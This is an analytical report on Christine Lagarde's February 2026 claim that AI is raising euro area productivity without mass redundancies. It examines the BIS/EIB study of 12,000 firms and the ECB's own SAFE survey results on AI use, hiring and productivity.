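# Lagarde's claim that AI is raising euro area productivity without mass redundancies

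## What Lagarde told the European Parliament on 26 February 2026

Christine Lagarde is the President of the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the 21 European Union (EU) countries that use the euro (the euro area). On Thursday 26 February 2026, she told a committee of the European Parliament in Brussels that artificial intelligence (AI) was increasing productivity, the amount that workers produce in a given time. She also said that the "waves of redundancies" many people feared from AI had not yet appeared. Redundancies are dismissals of workers whose jobs are no longer needed. Lagarde made the remark near the end of a reply to a question about inflation and interest rates. Alongside it, she made further claims about Europe and small firms, and acknowledged that the ECB did not yet know how AI would affect employment.

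### The ECB and the monetary dialogue

The ECB's primary objective is price stability, which it defines as 2% inflation over the medium term. Its main tool is the interest rate. When its 27-member Governing Council raises rates, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Cutting rates has the opposite effect. Three days before the hearing, in her Washington lecture *Turning size into scale*, Lagarde (2026) recalled that the Council had raised rates by 4.5 percentage points in just over a year when inflation surged, then cut them by 2 points. Inflation peaked at 10.6% in October 2022 and was down to 1.7% by January 2026. On 5 February, the Council left rates unchanged for the fifth time in a row.

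The ECB sets these rates, not governments or the Parliament. It has full discretion over its instruments, and in exchange it must explain itself to the elected representatives of EU citizens. The ECB's *Accountability* page traces this duty to Article 284(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and lists the ways the bank fulfils it, including an annual report, written answers to members' questions and a quarterly appearance by the President before the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs. The Treaty allows the committee to hear the President, but the quarterly schedule is a practice that the ECB and the Parliament developed themselves. The Parliament calls each of these hearings a "monetary dialogue". Members can question and criticise the President, but they cannot change rates, and her remarks there are not policy decisions.

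The committee picks the subjects beforehand, and for 26 February it chose the ECB's current policy and the gap between actual inflation and what people believe it to be. In December 2025 the typical respondent to the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey, which covers about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries each month, put inflation over the past year at 3.2%, when the official figure was 2.0%. The European Parliament's *Monetary policy* page lists four expert papers for the session, two on each subject, and none has AI in its title. Lagarde did not mention AI in her prepared speech either. In *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, Lagarde (2026) mentioned investment in "digital technologies" once, as one of several things likely to support growth, and spent most of the remaining time on why shoppers overestimate inflation.

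Her remarks on AI therefore came in the question-and-answer part, where the rules allowed a minute and a half for a question and three minutes for an answer. The official transcript, the European Parliament's *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (2026), is the fullest record of them.

### Ferber's question

Markus Ferber, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party group, spoke first. He asked two questions in German, both tied to inflation. One was about the weak dollar, and the other was about an argument made very prominently, he said, by someone in the United States who was due to take on responsibility for monetary stability. Ferber did not name the person.

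Ferber described an argument that AI could raise productivity so much that price pressures would fall for structural reasons, allowing central banks to set lower rates. The usual reasoning is that when each worker produces more, each unit costs less to make, so a firm can raise wages without raising prices. Ferber asked whether the ECB saw similar tendencies in its own forecasts, and how Lagarde rated AI's potential effect on inflation expectations and productivity growth.

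Lagarde dealt with the dollar first, then spoke about AI for roughly 250 words without mentioning inflation or interest rates. She answered the productivity half of Ferber's question but not the monetary half, and brought up the labour market although he had not asked about jobs. Ferber used his follow-up to ask about private credit funds, so nobody asked her to quantify the productivity gain or say which surveys she had in mind. The Greek socialist Nikos Papandreou returned to the subject in passing, remarking that nobody would have had to discuss Ferber's "good question" five years earlier. Lagarde answered that it would not have come up even three years earlier, and called the pace of change "just incredible".

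### The reply and its four claims

Lagarde began by saying that there had been a massive wave of AI investment in the United States and significant investment in Europe too. She said the American investment went mostly into producing AI and the European investment into spreading it through the economy. She then made four claims about the results, which call for different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Lagarde's words | Source she gave |
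|---|---|---|
| AI is increasing productivity | "What we are seeing for the moment is that it's increasing productivity" | "some results and some data"; then "the literature" |
| Europe is not behind | "Europe is not lagging behind"; it is "equally benefiting" | "our data and our surveys" |
| Smaller firms gain too | "including in the SME sector" | "our data and our surveys" |
| Redundancies are not yet visible | "we are not yet seeing consequences in terms of the labour market" | Apparently "the literature" |

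Lagarde made the productivity claim twice, more weakly the second time. She first said that AI was "increasing productivity", then a few sentences later that the massive investment was leading to "some productivity improvement". She gave no figure, period or measure. In Washington she had been more specific, saying that firms that had deployed AI were seeing gains of around 4% on average. She took that number from a study of European firms by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank (EIB), and it applies to firms that adopted AI, not to the whole economy. Three months before the hearing, Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, had told an audience in Bratislava that AI's aggregate impact was "still barely visible in the data". The two statements can both be true, since gains inside some firms can be too small or too recent to move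 a national total. But listeners in Brussels could not tell whether she meant productivity in some firms or in the whole economy.

Lagarde's claim about Europe covered only the benefit from using AI. She opened it with the words "on this front", having just said that production of the technology was predominantly American. She was gloomy about Europe's position in production. *The Irish Times*' *EU missing the boat on AI, Lagarde warns* (November 2025) quoted her as saying that Europe had "already missed the opportunity to be a first mover in AI". In the Washington lecture she conceded that Europe was not leading in frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and argued that the larger gains might come from applying them.

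Even with that restriction, "equally benefiting" is the hardest part of the reply to support. The best evidence for it in the Washington lecture is an EIB survey in which almost half of EU manufacturers said they used AI and big data, against fewer than a third of American ones. The survey result covers only manufacturing, combines AI with other data tools, and measures use rather than gains. Lagarde also said in that lecture that current estimates of AI's impact on growth are larger for the United States. A month after the hearing, her colleague on the ECB's Executive Board, Lane (2026), said in *AI and the euro area economy* that both investment in AI and the rate at which firms deploy it are "significantly lower in Europe than in the United States". That gap is compatible with equal gains for each firm that adopts AI, but hard to reconcile with equal gains for the two economies.

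Lagarde returned to a tone of warning later in the year. In August she warned that Europe could still be left behind, according to the headline of Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026). *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026) reported that in Vienna in September she wanted the financing of AI to become Europe's top priority, and said that productivity could then rise by up to 4% over a decade. That figure matches the one from Washington, but it refers to a possible future gain for the economy, while the Washington figure was an estimate of a past gain in firms that had adopted AI.

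SME stands for small or medium-sized enterprise, in EU practice a firm with fewer than 250 employees. Lagarde included SMEs in her sentence about Europe but said nothing separate about them. In a later speech, Lane offered some support from the ECB's Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE). SMEs that already made significant use of AI expected to devote a larger share of their investment to it than large firms did, and he concluded that some SMEs were at the forefront of adoption. However, these spending plans don't show that productivity has risen. Investment is also an imperfect measure of use, since staff can work with a free chatbot in a firm that spends nothing on AI. In the same speech, Lane listed the prevalence of SMEs among the factors that hold back adoption in Europe.

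Lagarde first said that AI's impact on the labour market was "what we don't know yet". She then said that the consequences, and the feared redundancies, were not yet visible, and promised that the ECB would be "extremely attentive". The sentence containing her claim starts with what "the literature" shows about productivity and switches halfway to what "we" are not yet seeing. It is therefore unclear whether she meant that researchers had looked for job losses and found none, or that the ECB had not noticed any. If she meant the ECB, the claim is only an observation about early 2026, and a fairly weak one if the effects take years to build up.

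### The data and surveys behind the reply

More than half an hour later, Lagarde gave a partial account of her sources. Ľudovít Ódor, a Slovak member of the liberal Renew group, had asked whether the ECB looked into problems with measuring inflation. He pointed out that statisticians struggle with free digital services and with phones that improve while their price stays the same.

Lagarde replied that the bank tries to measure the impact of technology through expenditure, investment, usage, and output as it relates to productivity. She said it relies on the figures it receives and on regular corporate surveys, in which it asks firms, for instance, whether they are considering massive investment in AI.

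This only partly clarifies what Lagarde meant by "our surveys". Her example was a question about investment, which a firm can answer accurately without knowing whether its staff produce more per hour. Later in the session she named SAFE, but in connection with bank lending, and the Consumer Expectations Survey, in connection with perceived inflation. In the European Parliament's transcript, she never identifies a survey that had measured a productivity gain from AI. The 4% in her Washington lecture came from outside the ECB.

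### Why higher productivity can go with more or fewer jobs

Economists usually measure labour productivity as output per hour worked or per person employed. It can rise because each worker has more equipment and software, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because a firm gets more out of the labour and capital it already has. This second kind of gain appears in the statistics as total factor productivity, the part of output growth left after counting growth in labour and capital. Lagarde did not say which she meant, but her remark that massive investment was leading to the improvement suggests capital deepening. Lane used that term when he cited the 4% gain in March. The distinction matters because a gain from capital deepening must first cover the cost of the software and machines that produced it.

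Neither measure settles what happens to jobs. Take an invented bookkeeping firm with ten employees, who prepare 1,000 sets of annual accounts a year, or 100 each. The owner buys AI software that reads invoices and drafts the entries, and each employee now completes 125 sets in the same working hours. Labour productivity has risen by 25%. The number of people the firm needs is the number of accounts it sells divided by 125:

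- If it still sells 1,000 sets, it needs eight people, two fewer than before.
- If lower prices or quicker service bring sales up to 1,250, it needs the same ten.
- If sales reach 1,500, it needs twelve.

Employment rises only when sales grow faster than output per worker. The productivity figure is the same in all three cases, so readers can't tell how AI's productivity gains affected jobs without also knowing what happened to sales.

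With a gain of 4%, the size Lagarde mentioned in Washington, the pressure on jobs is much smaller. Each bookkeeper would complete 104 sets, and with flat sales the firm would need 9.6 people instead of 10. It could absorb the difference by cutting overtime slightly. A company of 1,000 people would have about 38 surplus jobs, and one year of 4% sales growth would eliminate that surplus. If the average gain is that modest, the absence of mass dismissals in early 2026 is unsurprising and is little evidence of what a larger gain would do.

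The owner of the firm that shrinks from ten to eight could make two bookkeepers redundant, or could decide not to replace two who retire or leave for other work. Two jobs disappear either way, but in the second case nobody is dismissed, and the people who lose out are applicants who find no vacancy. Lagarde spoke of redundancies in waves, the most visible form that a fall in employment can take. A slow decline in hiring could go on for some time without contradicting her.

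The 500 extra clients of the firm that grows to twelve may be new to the market, or they may have come from a rival that did not buy the software and now has too many staff. Someone who looked only at the firm with the software would see productivity and employment rise together, and would miss the jobs the rival cut.

In an April 2025 speech, Lagarde cited a real case that resembles the first line of the list more than the others. She said the productivity effects of AI were already visible in the American technology sector, where output was expanding while employment fell (ECB, 2025).

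### How the press reported it

The same day, Reuters published a three-sentence report by Korany and Canepa, *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says*, which the Cyprus Mail and other outlets reprinted. It quoted Lagarde as saying that AI was increasing productivity and, in the report's next sentence, that the ECB was not yet seeing the feared redundancies. The quotations match the official transcript apart from small differences in wording, but Lagarde spoke four and a half sentences between them.

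The omitted passage contained most of what a reader would need to judge the claim: Lagarde's statement that Europe was not lagging, her mention of SMEs, her references to the ECB's data and surveys and to the literature, and her admission that the labour market effect was not yet known. Reuters also left out Ferber's question, so a remark made in a discussion of inflation and interest rates reads like an announcement about employment. A three-sentence dispatch has to leave things out, though, and Korany and Canepa kept the word "yet" and the promise to stay attentive.

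The opening sentence of the Reuters report slightly changes Lagarde's meaning in two places. She said that AI was increasing productivity, without saying where, and then spoke of "Europe". Reuters wrote "the euro zone", which is smaller than Europe or the EU and which she did not mention in her remarks on AI. She also said that the ECB was not yet *seeing* consequences for jobs, whereas Reuters reported that AI was not yet *causing* a wave of layoffs. The ECB might not see an effect because there is none, because it is small, or because the data arrive late, and Lagarde had just said that she did not know what the effect would be.

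Journalists with more space emphasised different things. Van Gaal (2026), in *EU not 'lagging' US in AI-productivity gains, Lagarde tells MEPs* for the Brussels news site EUobserver, led with the comparison with America, then noted that Europe was "vastly behind" in the technology itself and quoted the line about SMEs. Vasques (2026), in *Lagarde*, a longer report for Euronews, kept to the committee's chosen subject of perceived inflation and did not mention AI. European Interest's *MEPs quiz ECB's Lagarde on future steps of the ECB* (2026) correctly recorded that members had asked about AI's possible effect on inflation, but did not report an answer.

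## The study of 12,000 firms that found a 4% productivity gain

The 4% gain that Lagarde quoted in Washington comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026). Two of the six authors work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, and four work at the EIB, the EU's lending arm. The BIS published the paper on 23 January 2026, about a month before the hearing, and the EIB issued its own edition.

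Lagarde did not name any paper when she told the committee what "the literature" showed, but this one closely fits her description. The authors found higher productivity and no fall in employment in European firms that used AI. They present their study as the first causal evidence on the question for Europe, so she had few alternatives.

### The firms, the years and the question about AI

The EIB's annual investment survey covers about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. According to Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025*, it targets firms with five or more employees, with roughly 400 interviews in each EU country, so it leaves out the smallest businesses as well as banks and insurers. Aldasoro and colleagues linked the firms' answers to Orbis, a database of company accounts. The accounts record how many people a firm employs but not their hours, so labour productivity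 here means output per person employed.

The study counted a firm as an adopter if it used "big data analytics and AI technologies" in its operations. That definition could include a supermarket chain that ran statistical software on its loyalty-card data but had nothing most people would now call AI. Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) put the share of adopters in 2024 at around 36% in both the EU and the United States. EU statistics on AI alone are much lower. IPE's *Macro brief* reported 20% of firms in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, which implies 13.5% in 2024. The two sources may also select and weight firms differently, but some of the study's adopters probably used only data analytics.

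*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, says the study uses data from 2019–2024 and separates adopters from non-adopters, but does not record the type of AI, its purpose, or whether the firm bought or built it. Such details can matter, as the review also lists French research in which AI made productivity growth more volatile, mainly at firms that had bought the technology.

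Most of the data predate generative AI, which writes text or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Finance Connect reported that the 2025 interviews took place between April and July. If earlier rounds took place in similar months, four of the six ended before ChatGPT's release. The 4% is therefore largely an estimate for older uses such as sales forecasting and fault detection, although the last rounds cover the early period of office chatbots. It cannot reflect anything firms adopted in 2025 or 2026.

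### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

*Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses* (2023) compares British firms that use AI with those that don't. It reports that labour productivity was 35% higher among the adopters, even after adjusting for size, industry and use of cloud computing, but warns that this figure overstates the effect of AI.

Well-managed firms tend to be more productive and to try new tools early, so part of the 35% is due to good management. Causation can also run backwards, because a firm with high profits can more easily afford the software. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if someone has measured them, and no survey measures everything that makes a firm well run.

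A vague definition of AI causes an error in the opposite direction. If some firms counted as adopters hardly use AI, the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters will be smaller than the difference between true users and non-users.

### How American firms stand in for European ones

Aldasoro and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more likely to use AI but has no other connection with its productivity. A lottery for free AI software would be ideal, because if the winners became more productive than the losers, the software would be the only explanation. Without a lottery, the researchers used the behaviour of similar firms in the United States. They adapted the idea from Rajan and Zingales (1998), a study of finance and growth that measured characteristics of industries in one economy and applied them to the same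 industries in other countries.

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each EU firm, find American firms in the same sector and of similar size, with similar levels of innovation and investment, similar management practices and similar use of outside finance.
2. Calculate the share of those American firms that use AI, and assign it to the EU firm.
3. Use that share to predict whether the EU firm uses AI.
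4. Estimate how labour productivity varies with the predicted use of AI, instead of the actual use.

In standard notation, steps 3 and 4 are two equations for firm *i* in year *t*:

- AI use(*i,t*) = π × Z(*i,t*) + controls + error
- log productivity(*i,t*) = β × predicted AI use(*i,t*) + controls + error

Z is the share of American peers that use AI, and π measures how strongly Z predicts AI use in Europe. β is the effect of AI on productivity, and a gain of 4% corresponds to a β of about 0.04. The controls include financial variables and fixed effects for country, sector and year. A fixed effect removes the influence of whatever all the firms in a group have in common, such as being Portuguese, running hotels or answering the survey in 2020.

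An example with invented numbers shows how the two equations produce an estimate. Two groups of European firms have identical controls. AI use is 30% among the first group's American peers and 50% among the second group's. Among the European firms, it is 28% in the first group and 40% in the second, and output per worker is 0.48% higher in the second. Only 12 more firms in every hundred use AI in the second group, so if AI accounts for the whole difference in output, each of those firms must have gained 0.48% ÷ 0.12, or 4%.

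The division also magnifies errors. If the 0.48% were off by up to 0.3 points either way, the estimated gain could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%.

### Whether the American adoption rates are a sound instrument

The method works only under two conditions. AI use among the American peers must predict AI use in Europe, which researchers can check in the data. It must also be linked to European productivity only through AI use in Europe, which no test can fully establish.

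The authors defended the second condition in a column for the economics site VoxEU, which Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* quoted at length. They argued that American firms operate under different institutions, regulations and policies, so their adoption of AI reflects the technology rather than conditions in the EU. They added that the matched firms were "virtually identical" on the main characteristics they could observe.

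This argument covers shocks specific to Europe, but not shocks that hit the same industry on both continents. A very large shock of that kind came in 2020, when the pandemic closed shops in Europe and America and sent customers online. Suppose that American online retailers adopted AI to handle the extra orders, while their European counterparts sold more per employee simply because demand had jumped. American adoption and European productivity would then rise together, and the estimated effect of AI would include a gain that came from lockdowns. Fixed effects for retail and for 2020 would not correct this, because the first removes only what is permanent about retail and the second only what every industry experienced that year. The controls solve the problem only if they include a separate effect for each sector in each year.

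Even that would leave a problem within each sector. Two European manufacturers in the same year receive different values of Z only because they differ in size, innovation, investment, management or finance. The better-managed one is matched with better-managed American firms, which probably use more AI. But good management also raises productivity on its own, so unless the controls fully capture it, the instrument reintroduces the bias it was meant to remove. Matching European and American firms closely does not solve this, because firms that closely resemble each other are also more likely to face the same shocks.

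Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth in recent years, in both Europe and the United States. AI could explain this pattern, but so could something else that lifted the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic. Bick and colleagues did not claim to show causation.

The study is also limited by having only 800 American firms to stand in for 12,000 European ones. Each American firm represents about fifteen European firms on average, so one unusual American answer affects many European observations. The method therefore has less independent information than the figure of 12,000 suggests.

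Shared booms and good management would both tend to push the estimate up. But 4% is far below the 35% from the British comparison, which suggests that the American instrument removes much of the bias, although the two figures come from different countries and surveys. It is reasonable to treat 4% as the best available estimate for Europe in those years, and as more likely to be too high than too low.

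### Productivity, jobs and pay

The 4% is a difference in the level of productivity, not a rate of growth. If a firm's employees each produced €100,000 a year, the gain would raise that to €104,000, but the study gives no reason to expect another 4% the year after. Press reports did not always make this distinction. heise's *Economically significant* described American productivity growth of 2.7% in 2025 as a boom "of a similar magnitude", comparing a one-time gain in some firms with a year's growth in a whole economy.

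Aldasoro and colleagues state the 4% without a margin of error in their abstract, and people have usually quoted it that way since, including Lagarde in her Washington lecture. Instrumental variables generally give wider margins than plain comparisons, for the reason shown in the invented example, so the figure is better read as "a few per cent" than as exactly four.

The study found no adverse effect on employment at adopting firms in the short run. The correction matters here too, because growing firms hire people and buy software at the same time, so a plain comparison could make AI appear to create jobs. The instrument removes some of that bias, but failing to find job losses does not prove there were none. A 4% productivity gain would allow a firm with flat sales to cut 3.8% of its staff. If the margin of error on the employment estimate were five points either way, the study could not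 distinguish a cut of that size from no change.

The study compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, some of which are their competitors. If those competitors lose customers and staff, employment at the adopters looks better by comparison. Headcount can also stay stable while the people who hold the jobs change.

From the absence of job losses, the authors concluded that the gain came from capital deepening. Their employment result does rule out one explanation, that firms produced the same output with fewer people. It does not show whether each worker had more capital or the firm made better use of what it had. Economists separate the two with a standard formula:

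growth in output per worker = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker

If capital's share of income is one third, a common assumption, a firm needs 12% more capital per worker, such as equipment and software, to raise productivity by 4% through capital deepening alone. A firm that has only taken out a few AI subscriptions is unlikely to have added that much.

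*Europe's position in the global AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026), a later paper by three of the study's six authors, reported that firms which adopted big data analytics and AI had higher total factor productivity, which excludes capital deepening. The earlier study had attributed its 4% gain to capital deepening. Part of the conflict may come from accounting, because the later paper measured capital by fixed assets. A firm that rents AI by subscription adds nothing to its fixed assets, so any gain is counted as total factor productivity. Lane described the 4% as capital deepening in March, but that is the least secure part of the study.

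Gizchina reported that adopting firms had higher total pay and, with headcount unchanged, higher pay per worker. Higher average pay can mean that existing employees got raises or that better-paid specialists replaced people who left. It remained unclear whether the increase would last or reach workers without advanced skills.

These findings cover only the short run, and there is some reason to expect the longer run to differ. *From the firm- to the application-level* lists a study of American establishments in 2017 and 2021 in which older establishments lost productivity after adopting AI, before seeing longer-run gains. If European firms follow the same path, their eventual gains could exceed 4%. The effect on jobs could also come later, once firms have reorganised their work around the software.

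### Firm size, training and software

By the survey's definition, 45% of large firms (those with more than 250 employees) used AI, compared with 24% of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Medium and large firms also had the biggest productivity gains, and according to Gizchina, small firms barely benefited.

The study supports Lagarde's phrase "including in the SME sector" for medium-sized firms but gives it little support for small ones. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that SMEs lagged in AI adoption in every country she examined. Using data for 2021–2025, she also found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. Her result agrees with the direction of the 4% gain but cannot confirm its size, because she used fixed effects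 without an instrument.

AI seems to raise productivity more in firms that also spend on training, software and data. Researchers typically estimate this by adding the product of AI use and such spending to the second equation. The published accounts agree on the numbers, 5.9 for an extra percentage point of spending on training and 2.4 for one on software and data, but not on the units. Slashdot reports that training raises AI's effect by 5.9%, which would turn a gain of 4% into 4.2%. Gizchina reports that it adds 5.9 percentage points, which would turn 4% into 9.9%, but elsewhere in the same article says that it multiplies the effect by 5.9, which would give almost 24%. The last is surely a mistake, but the first two lead to very different advice for a firm with a limited budget.

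Firms choose how much to train their staff, and those that spend heavily on training may also be better at introducing any new technology. An instrument for AI use doesn't correct for that. The finding is a good reason to suspect that bought software does little on its own, but it doesn't establish what return a firm would get from a training course.

### From a gain in some firms to a gain for the economy

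A 4% gain at adopting firms becomes a much smaller gain for the whole economy, because many firms do not adopt and some adopted long ago. As a first approximation:

gain for the economy = business share of total output × rise in adopters' share of business output × gain per adopter

The table below applies this, assuming in every row that non-financial businesses produce 60% of total output and that each new adopter makes a one-time gain of 4%. The increases in adoption are also assumptions. The last two increases start from 46%, the share of EU firms that used big data analytics and AI in 2025, according to Revoltella and colleagues. This treats a share of firms as a share of output.

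| Assumed rise in adopters' share of business output | Period | Gain in the level of productivity | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 years | 0.24% | 0.05 points |
| 25 points | 5 years | 0.60% | 0.12 points |
| 46 points, as if no firm had used AI before 2019 | 6 years | 1.10% | 0.18 points |
| 54 points, as if every remaining firm adopted | 10 years | 1.30% | 0.13 points |

In the second row, a quarter of the business sector takes up AI within five years, and productivity growth rises by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. A change that small is easy to miss among the normal fluctuations in official productivity growth.

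The formula doesn't account for the fact that large firms gain more and produce a large share of output, which would make the true total higher. It also leaves out customers of adopting firms, who may benefit from lower prices or better supplies. But it doesn't adjust for sales that an adopter takes from a rival, which raise the adopter's productivity without adding to the economy's output.

In its *Investment Report 2025/26* (2026), the European Investment Bank published its own version of this calculation, crediting AI with about 12% of the productivity increase since 2019. Revoltella and colleagues reported that average growth in total factor productivity between 2019 and 2025 was 0.34 percentage points higher than it would have been without big data and AI. If 0.34 points is 12% of the total, the total is about 2.8%. If that is growth per year, the surveyed firms' productivity grew unusually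 fast by European standards. If it is growth over the whole six years, which seems more plausible, AI contributed about 0.06 points a year, close to the first row of the table.

The evidence for this estimate is also weaker than the evidence for the 4%. Revoltella and colleagues followed the same firms over time, which removes permanent differences between them, but they did not use the American instrument. When a firm adopted AI as part of a wider overhaul, their estimate of AI's effect includes the results of the whole overhaul.

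ECB staff have made a larger estimate for the future. In a speech on 4 December 2026, ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić said that fast AI adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*. The estimate covers the next decade, and slower adoption would roughly halve the gain, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026). Over ten years, fast adoption could raise productivity by a total of 3% to 4%, in line with the "up to 4%" that Lagarde mentioned in Vienna.

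Even if every remaining firm adopts AI, as in the last row of the table, the gain falls slightly short of even the slower path. Reaching 0.3 points a year under the same assumptions would require each new adopter to gain about 9% instead of 4%. Otherwise AI would also have to raise productivity in banks, in public services and in the firms that already use it.

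## What the ECB's own survey of firms shows

The 4% estimate came from economists at two other institutions, but Lagarde told the committee that "our data and our surveys" showed Europe benefiting from AI. Her words best fit SAFE, a survey of firms, mainly about credit, that the ECB runs with the European Commission. In 2025 the ECB added questions on AI to two rounds, and its economists have since used the answers to study hiring and productivity. They found no sign that firms using AI were shedding staff overall, and no general difference in productivity between firms that used AI and those that did not.

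### The questions of June and December 2025

The ECB interviews between 5,000 and 6,000 non-financial firms every quarter, mostly by telephone. The two rounds that asked about AI covered 12 euro area countries: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain. A general manager, finance director or chief accountant usually answers. More than 90% of the firms have fewer than 250 employees.

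In June 2025 the ECB asked 5,367 firms whether they had ever invested in AI and how much of their investment over the past year had gone to it. The ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the second quarter of 2025 found that 34% had invested in AI. On average, those firms put 5.6% of their total investment into it.

Two rounds later, between 19 November and 15 December, the ECB instead asked 5,067 firms about their use of AI, which it defined as predictive tools such as image recognition, generative tools such as chatbots, and software that automates routine office tasks. Managers chose one of four descriptions of their firm's use. According to the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the fourth quarter of 2025, 27% of firms did not use AI, 33% used it very infrequently or in experiments, 31% used it moderately and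 7% used it significantly.

The ECB let each manager decide what "significant" meant. A designer who works alone and uses an image generator all day could reasonably choose that answer, and so could a carmaker that has rebuilt a production line around AI. The 7% therefore measures how important managers think AI is to their own firm, and those firms may have little else in common.

### Why the published shares differ

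ECB publications give several figures for how many firms use AI or invest in it. The highest is ten times the lowest, although all of them come from these two rounds.

| Share of firms | What it counts | Round |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Any use, including experiments; larger firms count for more | December 2025 |
| Two thirds | Any use; apparently every firm counts equally | December 2025 |
| 38% | Moderate or significant use | December 2025 |
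| 7% | Significant use | December 2025 |
| 34% | Any investment, past or present; larger firms count for more | June 2025 |
| A quarter | The same investment question; apparently every firm counts equally | June 2025 |

The "two thirds" and the "quarter" come from Lebastard and Sondermann's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a post on the ECB's blog. The other figures come from the ECB's survey reports and a longer study by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*. Lebastard and Sondermann do not say how they weighted the answers, but the "two thirds" may be an unweighted share, since 3,268 of the 5,067 firms in the longer study, just under 65%, used AI.

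The official figure is higher because the ECB weights each answer by the economic importance of the firm's size class, sector and country. Large firms, 87% of which use AI, make up only 8% of the sample, but the published percentages imply that they carry about 36% of the weight. Weighting would also explain most of the gap between the two figures for investment in AI, 34% and a quarter. Among large firms, 47% had invested in AI, which implies about 27% among SMEs. Counting every firm equally would then give about 28%.

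Free tools account for much of the gap between use and investment. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) found that most German establishments with generative AI relied on freely available tools, and only about half had spent money on the technology. It also found that one in four German establishments used generative AI, while in SAFE 77% of German firms used AI of some kind. Much of that difference is probably because SAFE counts experiments and older forms of AI and gives large firms more weight.

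The 7% matters more than the 70% for a claim about productivity or jobs, because a firm where someone occasionally tries a chatbot has had little chance to become more productive or need fewer staff.

### How AI users compare in hiring

Lebastard and Sondermann published their post on 4 March 2026, six days after the hearing. They wanted to know whether firms that used AI were more or less likely to have added staff than similar firms that did not. SAFE records whether a firm's number of employees fell, stayed the same or rose over the quarter, so the outcome has three ordered values. The authors used a method designed for such data, an ordered probit. It assumes that each firm has an unobserved tendency to grow its workforce:

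tendency = *b* × AI use + controls + error

In the model, a firm reports a fall in staff if its tendency is below a lower threshold, a rise if its tendency is above an upper threshold, and no change otherwise. The computer finds the thresholds and the value of *b* that best fit the answers, then converts *b* into a change in the probability that a firm reports a rise.

The analysis compares similar firms by controlling for their size, age, sector and country, for recent changes in their turnover, investment, profitability and outlook, and for their investment plans for the coming year.

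Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference between AI users as a whole and non-users. Firms that used AI intensively were about 4% more likely to have added staff, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely. Their chart shows these effects as changes in probability, so if 20 in every 100 comparable firms without AI had added staff (an invented figure), about 24 in every 100 intensive users would have. Small firms accounted for the effect, and AI made no difference to employment in large firms.

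The control for turnover makes this more informative than a simple count of who is hiring. If AI were already replacing workers, a firm that used it heavily should need fewer people than a rival with the same change in sales. The analysis found the opposite, which is reasonable evidence that heavy users were not yet replacing staff on balance. It describes this result as consistent with most of the small body of European research on near-term effects, citing *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (2023) by Albanesi and co-authors and *AI and employment in Europe* (2025) by Guarascio and Reljic. Agreement with the 2023 study is only mildly reassuring, because that study's data must predate the spread of chatbots through offices.

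The 4% figure is based on few firms. If 7% of the sample used AI significantly, that is about 350 firms, and in a group of that size chance could move a hiring rate of 20% by four points either way. The controls may narrow that margin somewhat. The December sample contained only 383 large firms, of which about 30 would be significant users. A few large employers could make thousands of people redundant without any of those employers being in the sample.

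SAFE also records the change in the number of employees, not dismissals, so a firm that made five people redundant and hired six others counts as one that added staff. Lebastard and Sondermann write of "hiring and firing", but they measured the difference between the two.

### Firms that use AI to cut labour costs

The effect on employment depended on why firms used AI. In the December round, AI users could name their two main reasons for using it. Lebastard and Sondermann found that the growth in employment came from firms that used AI for research, development and innovation. They also found that firms using it to reduce labour costs were less likely to hire and more likely to lay people off, but that these firms made up 15% of users, too few to cancel out the overall positive effect.

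The share of AI-using firms that named personnel costs is probably higher than 15%, because that figure looks like a share of answers rather than of firms. Each firm could name two reasons, so shares of firms should add up to well over 100%. In the ECB's report on the December round, the shares add up to exactly 100%: 33% for improving core processes, 29% for supporting processes, 15% for personnel costs, 13% for research and innovation, and 10% for new products. If every AI-using firm named two reasons, close to 30% of them named personnel costs.

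This would not change the average effect on hiring, which was estimated from the individual firms. But it would mean that the group in which AI already goes with fewer jobs could be almost twice as large as the blog post suggests. Ferrando and colleagues report that cost cutting makes up 21% of the reasons in trade and 18% in construction and in accommodation and transport, but only 9% in information technology and research. Large and medium-sized firms attach more importance to it than the smallest firms do.

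These results do not prove that AI caused the cuts. A firm in trouble may both cut staff and adopt AI to save money. The controls for turnover and profitability only partly solve this problem, because managers may expect trouble before it shows up in the accounts.

### Whether AI makes firms grow or growing firms adopt AI

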